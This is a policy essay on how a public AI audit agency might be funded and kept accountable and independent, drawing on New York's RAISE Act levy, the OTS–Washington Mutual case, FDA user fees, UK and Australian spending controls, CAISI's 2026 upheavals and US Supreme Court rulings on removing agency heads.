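The department's levy on cryptocurrency companies is the best clue to what it might do. Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* explains that each company pays a charge based on its size and complexity, plus an equal share of the remaining cost. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* adds that the department sorts companies into small, medium and large by how much cryptocurrency they hold for customers and how many transactions they make in New York. The department sends four estimated bills a year, then a final one that corrects for the actual cost.

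A similar formula for AI would resemble the mixed formula in the example, and the final correction would deal with surpluses. But size categories might work badly with so few companies. If every payer had billions of dollars in revenue, all of them could fall into the "large" category and pay the same amount. The department would have to set the category boundaries with particular companies in mind, and those companies would know that it had.

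The judgment on the EU's fee suggests that New York should set out its formula in a formal regulation before it collects much money. The Act allows this because it gives the office broad power to make rules.

The penalties for not paying are uneven. A developer that fails to register, or to correct false information, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. For late payment, the same clause lets the office collect only the amount owed. The Act also forbids a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without paying its share. Enforcing that ban would be a very serious penalty, but a state would hesitate to cut off a product that millions of its residents use. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

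#### Setting up the office

The office, which the state calls DIGIT, is still small. In September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The department had already assigned some of its own technology and cybersecurity specialists to the work, and more full-time staff were to follow within weeks or months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The department has since opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January.

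This early work took place before developers had to start paying, so the state had to find the money elsewhere, at least for the time being. Any new agency that relies on a levy will have the same problem, because it needs staff to identify the companies before it can bill them.

New York is also using donations. A new centre at Binghamton University will test advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' safety plans. The Paypers reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. Donations spare both taxpayers and developers the expense, but they rarely continue forever, and the public would want to know whether any donors had invested in AI companies.

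DIGIT's costs should be modest at first, because the Act mainly requires it to receive and review documents. A proposed successor to the Act would add to DIGIT's work. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, the bill would require yearly outside safety audits and would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. Unlike the present revenue threshold, a spending threshold would include a company that trains very expensive models but has not yet earned much from them.

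The levy could also disappear before it has raised much. The draft Great American AI Act would stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models, according to FedScoop. If Congress passed it in that form, New York might lose the legal basis for the levy, and federal taxpayers would pay for CAISSI instead.

### Washington Mutual and its regulator

The main fear about levies is that an agency will go easy on the company that pays the most. People who share this fear often cite the US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings banks, known as thrifts. OTS had a single director and no board, and almost all its funding came from charges to those banks.

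Washington Mutual was OTS's largest payer. In 2010 the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation found that the bank had provided 12 to 15% of OTS's revenue between 2003 and 2008. In an email, the director of OTS called the bank's chief executive his "largest constituent". A Senate subcommittee under Carl Levin found that OTS examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over about five years. Their superiors took no forceful action until 2008, and in September of that year Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history.

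The money may explain only part of OTS's leniency toward Washington Mutual. OTS was also lenient with smaller banks. In May 2008 one of its senior officials allowed IndyMac, about a tenth of Washington Mutual's size, to count new capital as if it had arrived before the end of March, which made the bank look healthier than it was. OTS would have had little reason to do this if it had been protecting only its biggest source of income. Its leaders also believed in working with bank managers rather than confronting them, and Washington Mutual was making good profits for most of the period.

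The banks' freedom to leave may have mattered more than the size of any one payment. An American bank could switch regulators by changing its legal charter. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved its bank from another federal regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which gained a large new source of fees. An agency that has to attract and keep the companies it supervises has a reason to be lenient with all of them.

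An AI developer would find it harder to leave its regulator than a bank did. A national agency that audits developers would have no competing regulator at home, and New York's RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated in the state, so a developer could not escape its bill by moving its headquarters to Texas. But a developer's departure would do more damage, because the agency in the example got 50% of its money from one company, about four times the share that OTS got from Washington Mutual.

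The same reasoning applies even more strongly to private auditors. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one the next year, which a levy at least prevents.

### Deadlines in return for fees

Under a 1992 law, American drug companies pay fees to their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promised to decide on most applications by fixed deadlines. The FDA hired more reviewers with the money, and patients got new drugs much sooner. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry.

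In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before one of the deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. For drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds that the manufacturer later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were about five and a half times as high, and the odds that the drug later had to carry the FDA's most serious safety warning were more than four times as high. One explanation is that reviewers who were running out of time approved drugs they would otherwise have studied for longer.

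FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors, and that the link was no longer statistically significant after correcting them. Carpenter's team accepted the mistakes but maintained that a link remained. Manufacturers withdraw few drugs, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the result considerably. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline. The link is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

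Even if the link is real, it concerns the deadlines, not the fees. Taxpayer-funded reviewers would face the same pressure if Congress gave them the same deadlines. The fees matter because they gave the industry something to bargain with. AI developers would probably ask for a similar deal, since a developer that plans to release a model in March does not want to wait until June for an auditor's opinion. A legislature could agree to a levy without promising that auditors will reach a conclusion by a set date. It could still set a deadline for publishing reports, as long as auditors could write that they had not yet reached a conclusion.

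### Paying the agency a fixed sum

A government could follow the pipeline law to charge developers without making the agency depend on any one of them. Congress decided how much to spend on pipeline safety, and operators then paid for it. For AI audits, a legislature could fix the agency's budget for several years, pay it from the treasury and recover the money from developers through a levy. If developer A left or refused to pay, the treasury would be short $50 million until it could collect it from somebody else, but the auditors would still get their salaries.

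Under this arrangement, the agency's head would have no financial reason to worry about losing A. Developers would still pay, and taxpayers would take on the risk of a bad year. Developers could still lobby the legislature when the budget came up for renewal, and politicians who disliked an audit could threaten to cut the agency's budget. A five-year budget gives them fewer opportunities to do so than a yearly one, but it also makes it harder to increase funding quickly if AI develops faster than the legislature expected.

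## Who answers for the money when there is no board?

Once an agency has a secure budget, somebody has to make sure it spends the money lawfully and sensibly. A governing board would approve the budget, question the largest contracts and read the accounts before parliament saw them. Without a board, one official does most of this work, and the people who check that official mostly work outside the agency.

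### Following a pound through the year

Suppose Britain sets up an AI audit agency with a budget of £100 million for April 2027 to March 2028. The agency would have to follow *Managing Public Money* (2025), HM Treasury's rulebook for central government.

Ministers agree budgets for several years at a time in a spending review, but Parliament has to authorise each year's spending. The agency's parent ministry includes the £100 million in its Estimate, a document setting out for MPs how much the ministry wants to spend and on what. Parliament approves the Estimate in a Supply and Appropriation Act, usually in July, so MPs vote some money in advance to cover the spring.

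The agency also needs the Treasury's consent to spend. According to HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026), this consent usually comes through a delegation letter, which allows a ministry to spend up to certain limits without asking. The ministry sets similar limits for its agencies. An agency has to ask before it spends above those limits, and before any spending, whatever the amount, that is novel or contentious or could lead to costs elsewhere in the public sector. AI auditors would do many things for the first time, so they could spend a lot of time asking for permission.

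HM Treasury's *Reforms to spending control and accountability framework* (2026) gives departments and their accounting officers more responsibility for spending decisions. That would help an agency that has only a few weeks to test a new model, but it also makes more depend on the judgement of one official, the accounting officer.

The agency can now spend the pound, perhaps on renting computers. Its finance staff check the invoice, pay it and record the payment. After the year ends, the agency's accounting officer signs the accounts. The Comptroller and Auditor General (C&AG), who audits central government for parliament with the help of the National Audit Office (NAO), checks that the accounts are accurate and that the money went on what parliament approved. In the NAO's *HM Treasury accounts 2025-26*, for instance, the C&AG confirms that the Treasury stayed within the limits parliament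 voted.

The C&AG can also examine value for money, for example by asking whether the agency's auditors could have found the same faults with half the computing power. But the C&AG may not question the policy itself, such as whether the government should audit AI developers at all. The Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, holds hearings on many of the C&AG's reports. The accounting officer appears as a witness, and the government replies in a document called a Treasury Minute, as *Public spending the accountability framework* explains. The agency may have spent the money two years earlier, and the hearing cannot recover it, but an official who expects difficult questions in public has a good reason to be careful.

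A government in a hurry can skip few of these steps. A new public body needs legal powers before the government creates it. Projects that last no more than two years, or cost no more than £2.75 million a year, can sometimes go ahead without a specific law, but HM Treasury warns ministers not to use this exception to start a permanent service two years early. If a bill has passed its second reading in the House of Commons and is almost certain to become law, the Treasury can advance money for urgent work. *Spending in a Crisis* also covers ministerial orders for urgent spending that parliament has not yet authorised. Such an order might fund an investigation after a serious AI incident, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent agency.

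### When developers pay

A levy on developers would go through nearly the same process. Parliament would pass an act allowing the levy, a minister would set the rates in an order under that act, and the agency would still need spending limits, signed accounts and an audit. The Treasury's rulebook covers every body that counts as part of central government, including those funded by levies.

There are good reasons for the government to control the agency's spending. A company can replace a private auditor it thinks is wasteful, but it has no choice about paying a levy, so somebody else has to keep the costs down. The developers' customers bear part of the cost, and taxpayers would probably have to rescue an agency that ran up debts. The controls can still be frustrating. Even if every developer were willing to pay for expensive engineers, the agency would need special permission to exceed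 the government's pay limits.

Companies that pay a levy usually get extra information. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms and is funded by their fees, consults the firms every year on the rates it plans to charge. Australian agencies that recover their costs publish a cost recovery implementation statement, which explains what the work costs and how they calculated each charge.

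Companies can use this information to contest what they are charged. Estimates from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission showed its levy on financial advisers almost tripling in two years, partly because of the cost of court cases. The advisers protested, and in August 2021 the government cut the levy back to its earlier level for two years, at taxpayers' expense.

An itemised bill could also reveal too much if only five developers pay it. If spending on investigations doubled, and four developers knew that the agency was not investigating them, they could work out that it was investigating the fifth. The agency would do better to report such costs once a year and in broad categories.

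### The accounting officer's four tests

The Treasury appoints the permanent secretary of each department as that department's accounting officer. The permanent secretary normally appoints the head of each of the department's agencies as accounting officer for that agency. A ministry unit usually has no accounting officer of its own, so the permanent secretary normally answers for its spending.

An accounting officer personally signs the accounts and the annual report, and must make sure that spending meets four standards.

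- Regularity means that the spending has a legal basis and that parliament and the Treasury have authorised it. An agency could not use its audit budget to develop a chatbot for sale.
- Propriety means high standards of public conduct. Hiring a company that belongs to the director's brother could fail this test even if the contract was legal.
- Value for money means that the plan compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing, for the public finances as a whole.
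- Feasibility means that the agency can carry out the plan accurately and on time with the resources it has. A promise that ten people will audit every new model within a week would fail.

If a minister wants to spend money in a way that fails one of these tests, the accounting officer has to ask for a written direction. The direction makes the minister responsible for the decision. The accounting officer then carries out the direction and sends a copy to the C&AG, who normally tells the Public Accounts Committee.

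In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the permanent secretary of the Home Office, told the home secretary, Priti Patel, that he could not show that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would be good value, because there was too little evidence that it would deter others from crossing the Channel. Patel directed him to go ahead, and the government published both letters. The next government cancelled the scheme in July 2024 and put its cost at about £700 million. The published letters showed that Rycroft had not vouched for the scheme's value, although the direction did not save any of the money.

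This procedure would help an AI audit agency resist wasteful orders, but ministers are more likely to cause trouble by withholding money. A minister who wanted to shield a developer would be more likely to block an audit than to order an extra one, and an accounting officer would have little basis for demanding a direction when no spending is proposed.

The procedure also depends on one person wanting to spend the money and another being able to object, but in a single-head agency they are usually the same person. If the head decides to build a £3 million laboratory that the agency doesn't need, the head also certifies that it is good value. To guard against this, the Treasury's rulebook requires a board to support each accounting officer, but in a single-head agency that board can only advise.

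### Australia's accountable authority and its audit committee

Australia's Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013 gives every federal body an "accountable authority", which can be one person or a governing board. The duties are the same either way. According to Mondaq's summary, the accountable authority must promote the proper (efficient, effective, economical and ethical) use of public resources, the achievement of the body's purposes and the body's financial sustainability. The Act also requires it to set up systems for managing risk, cooperate with other bodies, and keep ministers informed. When it attaches conditions to public money, it must weigh the risks against the burden on recipients.

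Australia has no close equivalent of the British direction. A minister who approves spending must make reasonable inquiries and be satisfied that it is a proper use of the money, so the minister shares the duty from the start. But officials do not have to put objections in writing, and parliament may never learn of them.

The Act also requires an audit committee. The Australian Department of Finance's *Audit committee* describes the committee's job as giving the accountable authority independent advice and assurance. The committee needs at least three members, who can't include the agency's head or chief financial officer. They review the agency's accounts, risk management and internal controls. They also review its performance reporting, which the Australian Department of Finance's *A guide for non-corporate Commonwealth entities* (2021) contrasts with the more traditional roles of such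 committees. That review would be useful for AI audits. If an agency claimed to have found 40 serious faults in a year, the committee could ask who had judged them serious.

An audit committee can take over much of a board's financial supervision. It can ask why a large contract had only one bidder, or why the agency paid for computers that nobody used. But the accountable authority sets up the committee and can ignore its advice, and the committee cannot replace a bad agency head.

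A governing board does not guarantee better control. Sport Australia had a board when it was responsible for a A$100 million programme of grants to sports clubs, but the sports minister, Bridget McKenzie, chose the winners, and her office paid special attention to marginal constituencies. Australia's auditor-general, an outside auditor, uncovered this after the money had gone. The auditor-general reported in January 2020 and could find no clear legal authority for McKenzie to choose the winners.

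### The auditor-general's expenses

Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) shows what can go wrong when one person controls an agency's spending. Sir John Bourn became Comptroller and Auditor General (C&AG) in 1988. He was a corporation sole with complete discretion over his work and no fixed term, and only a vote of both houses of parliament could remove him. He also ran the NAO and was its accounting officer.

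Russell (2007), in *The spending watchdog and his lavish ways*, reported that Bourn had spent £336,000 on international travel over three years and that his wife had gone with him on 22 of the trips. He had also spent nearly £27,000 in restaurants over four years. The arms manufacturer BAE had hosted him at the British Grand Prix, and EDS, which supplied the government with computers, had hosted him at a polo event.

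The Public Accounts Commission, a group of MPs that oversees the NAO and is separate from the Public Accounts Committee, found no impropriety and said that Bourn had followed the existing rules. This suggests that the rules were too weak. The hospitality was arguably worse than the restaurant bills, because an auditor has to look impartial as well as be impartial. If the head of an AI audit agency accepted a day at the races from a developer, competitors would have reason to distrust the agency's next favourable report on that developer, even if it was accurate.

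Bourn left at the end of January 2008. According to The Independent's *Spending watchdog steps down after expenses row*, he instead attributed his departure to a change in the law that had made the job incompatible with his other post, overseeing the auditing profession. The embarrassment continued after he left. The NAO had failed to declare his chauffeur-driven car as a taxable benefit, and Accountancy Age's *NAO to pick up Sir John Bourn's chauffeur tax bill* (2008) reports that the office paid the £97,500 tax bill from its own budget.

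#### What the review found

The Commission asked John Tiner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, to review how the office was run. In *Review of the National Audit Office's Corporate Governance*, Tiner (2008) concluded that the office's governance fell short of best practice, even allowing for its unusual role.

On paper, the NAO had a "Senior Management Board" of Bourn, eight other executives and one outsider. The Public Accounts Commission's *Benchmarking the NAO against best practice and practice elsewhere* describes how Bourn appointed all the other members and set the senior executives' pay. The board met four times a year, and its members told Tiner that it had limited value. The office also had an audit committee with an experienced chair, but Bourn had chosen the committee's three outside members without an open competition, and two of them had stayed on after their terms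 ran out in 2007.

So an audit committee can't replace a board if its members owe their places to the person they are supposed to check. The Public Accounts Commission had already tried to fix this in July 2007. Its *Background to the review* explains that the committee's chair would look at the C&AG's planned expenses in advance and could take any concerns straight to the Commission. A similar right to go to parliament would make an AI audit agency's committee much more useful.

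#### Separating the findings from the office

Tiner sets out three reforms he considered in the Public Accounts Commission's *Proposed future governance framework*. The Commission could leave the C&AG's powers alone and tell each new C&AG what standards it expected. This would need no new law, but the C&AG would still choose the people who did the checking, and might take less notice of them over time. Parliament could instead transfer all the C&AG's powers to a board. Tiner thought this had a "fatal flaw", because the board would be responsible for audit judgements. Accountancy firms rely on individual partners for these judgements, and he wanted parliament to give the power to make them directly to the C&AG.

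He therefore proposed to separate the two jobs. The C&AG would keep sole control over the audits' conclusions and how they were reported, while a board made up mostly of outsiders would oversee the budget, strategy and internal controls. The Public Accounts Commission broadly agreed. Its report, *The role of the C&AG*, says that the old arrangements lacked proper checks because they gave "absolute priority" to independence.

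David Heald, a professor of accountancy who had advised the Commission until July 2008, thought this went too far. In *A reform too far* (Heald, 2008), he warned that a government could use the chair and the board to restrain the C&AG, especially in value-for-money work, which relies more on judgement. The C&AG would also have to spend time managing the board. Heald preferred a fixed term and an audit committee to oversee expenses, hospitality and outside jobs. He accepted that a very independent C&AG would sometimes cause problems, but thought one who took orders from the government would be worse.

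Heald was right that Bourn's expenses alone did not require a new board, since a stricter travel policy would have dealt with most of them. But Tiner had found a wider problem. Nobody independent was checking how the office was run, and a future C&AG might have wasted far more than Bourn's expenses.

Parliament followed Tiner's plan with some changes. Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the C&AG is still a corporation sole with complete discretion over audits, but serves a single term of ten years instead of the eight Tiner had suggested. The NAO became a separate legal body whose nine members are five outsiders, the C&AG and three employees. The NAO and the C&AG prepare the budget together and submit it to the Commission instead of the Treasury, although the Commission must consider the Treasury's advice.

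The reform seems to have worked. The *2025 Value for Money Governance Review* (2026), by the accountancy firm Crowe, found the NAO's governance effective and better than that of most organisations Crowe had examined. Crowe watched meetings and read papers, but it relied heavily on interviews and a survey of the people who govern the office, who had little reason to be harsh. The figures it quotes on audit quality are more mixed. All the financial audits that outsiders reviewed met the NAO's standards, but only 71% of those its own staff reviewed did. That could mean the staff were stricter or looked at weaker audits.

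Heald's main fear was that the board might put pressure on the C&AG over a report, but Crowe did not test whether this had ever happened. The Commission appoints the board's outside members, apart from the chair, so ministers can't easily fill the board with allies. The board of an AI audit agency would need similar protection.

### Computing bills and secret tests

An AI audit agency would also have bills that few MPs could judge, because hardly anyone knows what it should cost to test a frontier model. The agency might be unable to explain those bills in public without giving away a developer's secrets.

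One reason for high bills is that auditors need many attempts to find a rare fault. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of test runs, and the runs are independent. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the auditors need

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

runs. They need about 3,000 runs to catch a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, and about 30,000 for one that appears once in 10,000. If each run costs £100, the bill rises from £300,000 to £3 million. MPs could sensibly debate whether such a rare fault is worth ten times the money without knowing anything about the model.

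The agency could also publish what it pays for computing and how much of that computing goes unused. If it rents chips for £3 an hour each and leaves them idle 40% of the time, each hour of use costs £5. Parliament could compare that figure with what universities and companies pay.

The Treasury's spending limits could also interfere with audits. The Treasury values a flexible contract at the most the agency could spend over the contract's life, so a contract for up to £40 million of computing counts as £40 million even if the agency uses only £10 million. Under HM Treasury's *Delegated authority guidance*, the agency would have to get approval for novel spending before making any commitment. If it needed approval for each audit, officials could find out which developer was next and delay the test. One approval covering a year's computing would avoid this.

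#### How parliament examines other secret budgets

Parliaments already examine budgets that are much more secret than an AI audit agency's would be. British MPs approve a single sum for the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and the government keeps the details secret. The Comptroller and Auditor General (C&AG) audits the accounts. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both houses of parliament, can examine the agencies' spending in private and publishes reports with the sensitive passages removed. The C&AG already has a right to see sensitive documents, so an AI audit agency would need only a small committee of the same kind.

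Private scrutiny works only if the committee knows what to ask about. In the 1970s successive British governments secretly upgraded the Polaris nuclear missile in a programme called Chevaline. Its cost rose from an estimated £175 million in 1972 to about £1 billion, partly because of inflation, and parliament heard almost nothing about it until January 1980. The Public Accounts Committee complained in 1982, and the Ministry of Defence agreed to tell it about large secret projects. In 1987 the journalist Duncan Campbell reported that the government had nevertheless kept quiet about Zircon, a spy satellite expected to cost about £500 million. For AI audits, the law could require the agency to give the committee a full list of its contracts, so that MPs would not have to rely on anyone to mention them.

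MPs might not understand the agency's costs even if they had every document. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019, with engineers and scientists who can assess technical programmes. The NAO would need similar people to judge whether 30,000 test runs were necessary. Crowe found that the NAO was still working out how to develop or recruit digital skills. It could hire outside experts, but many of those who know what such tests should cost work for the developers.

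## What protects the agency's findings from political control?

Financial accountability does not stop a minister from softening an agency's findings. Laws against this usually limit how ministers can appoint and dismiss the agency's head, and what they can do to findings before publication. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had almost none of these protections in 2026.

### CAISSI's record in 2026

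In April, Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director. The White House forced him out after four days. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during President Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

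In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down an announcement about its work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Within about a week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. The centre kept testing models internally.

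There was a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how well a model breaks into computers could help a criminal choose one. But the halt was only partial. The centre, then called CAISI, posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after finishing it on 8 July (CAISI, 2026). On 23 July the centre and its British counterpart, UK AISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, also Chinese, completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

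Two reports are too few to show a policy, and the centre had instructions to study Chinese models. Still, a government can mislead the public without altering any report if it publishes the faults of foreign models and keeps those of domestic models secret.

Fall resigned in July, three months after taking the job. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also became the centre's acting director. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

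Congress's questions about the missing reports began in June, earlier than the August date given by the Associated Press. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research as far as possible. He argued in his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's public tests had warned businesses about flaws in Chinese models. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to justify both directors' departures, the deleted announcement and the halt in publishing. Khanna (2026) also complained that the centre had stopped publishing what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI plan had told it to do so "as appropriate", a phrase that left the decision to officials.

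On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to keep the United States ahead in AI. Eight days later, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director. A senior Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. By November, according to the two former officials quoted by the Associated Press, staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, so it is unclear whether Clayton's Force has any say over the centre's findings.

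None of these steps seems to have needed a vote in Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute defines the centre's responsibilities. Lutnick gave the centre its present role, and he or a successor could give that role to someone else.

### Would closeness to the president help?

A White House official defended the October move by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. The hope that closeness to Trump would also bring prominence and money is understandable, given the office's small budget.

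The events of June support this view. The government forced Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Transformer reports that CAISSI had apparently tested the model days before it went offline and that Fall had been briefed on what it could do, but that the results seem to have made little difference. The president's chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders had more influence. A director who regularly saw the president might at least have made sure the decision considered the evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute had that kind of access when it sent its November letter.

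But an adviser only has to convince the president, while an auditor also has to convince people who distrust the president, including foreign governments and the audited company's competitors. They will reasonably wonder whether the White House interfered with a report that passed through it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also worries that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge will push aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

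An agency could brief the president about an urgent danger on the day it found one and still keep some independence, as long as the president's staff had no power over the text or the date of its report.

### Open appointment

In an open appointment, the government advertises the job, a panel interviews candidates against published criteria, and the minister chooses from those who pass. This makes it difficult to give the job quietly to a party donor or a friend of the industry, though it works less well against a minister willing to wait.

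In 2021 British ministers reportedly wanted Paul Dacre, a former editor of the *Daily Mail*, to chair the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom. The interview panel judged him unsuitable. The government reran the competition with a different panel, and Dacre withdrew before it finished. In 2022 ministers appointed Michael Grade, who had run two broadcasters but was also a Conservative member of the House of Lords. The appointment procedure delayed the government by a year and caused it a good deal of embarrassment, but such a procedure may not be able to do more than that.

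For AI audits, a panel would need members who can tell a good security engineer from one who only speaks well. A public hearing before a parliamentary committee would also help, because the candidate could promise on the record to publish unwelcome findings. Neither measure would have helped in the case of Burns, whose qualifications were not the problem.

### A fixed term

An agency head with a fixed term does not have to please the minister each year to keep the job. This works best if the term is longer than the government's and cannot be renewed.

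A term also affects how soon a new government can choose the head. Suppose the head of an AI audit agency serves for seven years, and a new president takes office at a random point in that term. The president will wait 3.5 years on average for a vacancy, but the wait could be a day or almost seven years. Now suppose five commissioners serve overlapping seven-year terms, so that a seat falls vacant every 1.4 years. The president controls a majority after the third vacancy, which also takes 3.5 years on average but always comes between 2.8 and 4.2 years after the president takes office.

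If everyone serves a full term, a president who stays for four years has a 57% chance of choosing the single head and an 86% chance of choosing most of the commissioners. But in the first two years, the president has a 29% chance of choosing the single head and no chance of choosing most of the commissioners. A single head is therefore riskier for both the president and the agency.

All this assumes that the president has to wait for the agency head's term to end. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, a single-head agency inside the Labor Department, published weak employment figures and sharply reduced its earlier estimates for May and June. Within hours, Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that someone had rigged the numbers. She was about a year and a half into a four-year term, but the law did not require the president to have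 a good reason for ending it early.

### Removal protection

Protection against removal, which McEntarfer lacked, can work. Richard Cordray, the first confirmed director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, was a Democrat with a five-year term, and the president could dismiss him only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or serious misconduct. Many Republicans urged Trump to dismiss him in 2017, but Trump did not, and Cordray stayed until he chose to leave that November.

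A government can also get around removal protection by abolishing the job. András Jóri became Hungary's data protection commissioner in 2008 for a six-year term. In January 2012 the government replaced his office with a new authority under someone else. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law, because a supervisor who can lose the post early through a reorganisation may obey the government to keep it. By then Jóri had been out of office for more than two years. An act creating an AI audit agency could guarantee its head an equivalent post until the term ends if parliament reorganises the agency. A later parliament could repeal that clause, but it would have to do so openly.

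### From *Seila Law* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

In the United States, the Supreme Court has removed nearly all of this protection. Until recently, two precedents shaped the law. In *Myers* (1926), the court held that the president could dismiss executive officials at will. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), it allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from such dismissal, because it regarded their work as closer to that of judges and legislators.

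*Seila Law* (2020) began when a Californian law firm refused to give documents to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, arguing that the bureau's structure was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. It reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so those who use that power must answer to the president, and a single director with wide powers and protection from removal answered to almost nobody. The court did not change the rule for expert commissions. A year later, *Collins v. Yellen* applied the same reasoning to the single director of the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

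For the next few years, anyone designing a US agency whose leadership would be protected from removal at will by the president had to choose a board. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Seila Law*, thought this was backwards. A president can supervise one person more easily than a group, so a protected commission is a greater threat to presidential control than a protected director.

The court has since settled the inconsistency by removing the protection for commissions too. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Their dismissal letters contained no accusation of misconduct, and the only reason given was that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*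 that Trump had acted lawfully and that the law's limits on dismissing commissioners were unconstitutional. CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* describes the decision as expanding the president's power to dismiss officials whom Congress had tried to shield.

#### What the ruling leaves

Federal board members and single agency heads now have about the same protection from removal. A board may even be easier to capture in one respect, because a president can change its balance without appointing anyone. When Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, the two remaining Republicans could carry on without them. A president who dismisses a single head has to find a replacement, or at least an acting one.

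According to National Law Review, Chief Justice John Roberts kept the 1935 ruling only for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". An AI audit agency that could fine developers or demand their records would almost certainly exercise executive power. A laboratory that tests models with the developers' consent and publishes the results has a better claim to the exception, but no court has decided whether it would qualify.

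The court has also treated the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, as a special case. In a May 2025 order, it called the bank "uniquely structured" and linked it to the national banks of the early republic. An AI audit agency would have no such history.

Congress could instead place an auditor in its own branch of government. The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office without a board, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Congress could therefore probably give an AI auditor this protection only if the auditor reported findings and did not order developers to fix problems. Even an auditor who only reported would be new, since the Government Accountability Office mainly examines the government and not private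 companies.

*Slaughter* concerns federal agencies, so it does not bind other countries or directly determine what a state such as New York may do with its own officials.

A weaker protection, requiring the president to give reasons for a dismissal, may survive even at federal level. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks from inside the Treasury Department, serves a five-year term. The president can remove the Comptroller earlier for any reason, but must explain the removal to the Senate. Canada's cabinet must likewise give parliament its reasons for dismissing the Superintendent of Financial Institutions. A duty to give reasons would not have kept McEntarfer in her job, but the president would have had to defend her dismissal formally.

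### What separate funding did for the consumer bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was created with a second defence, funding that did not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. The director decided how much was "reasonably necessary" and requested it from the Federal Reserve, up to 12% of the central bank's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. By 2025 that limit was roughly $800 million a year.

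This protected the bureau from its opponents in Congress, as intended. Many Republicans had opposed the bureau from the start, but they could not cut its funding through the yearly budget, so it kept its funding even when they held both houses. Payday lenders then argued in court that the arrangement violated Congress's constitutional power over spending. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in May 2024 by seven votes to two.

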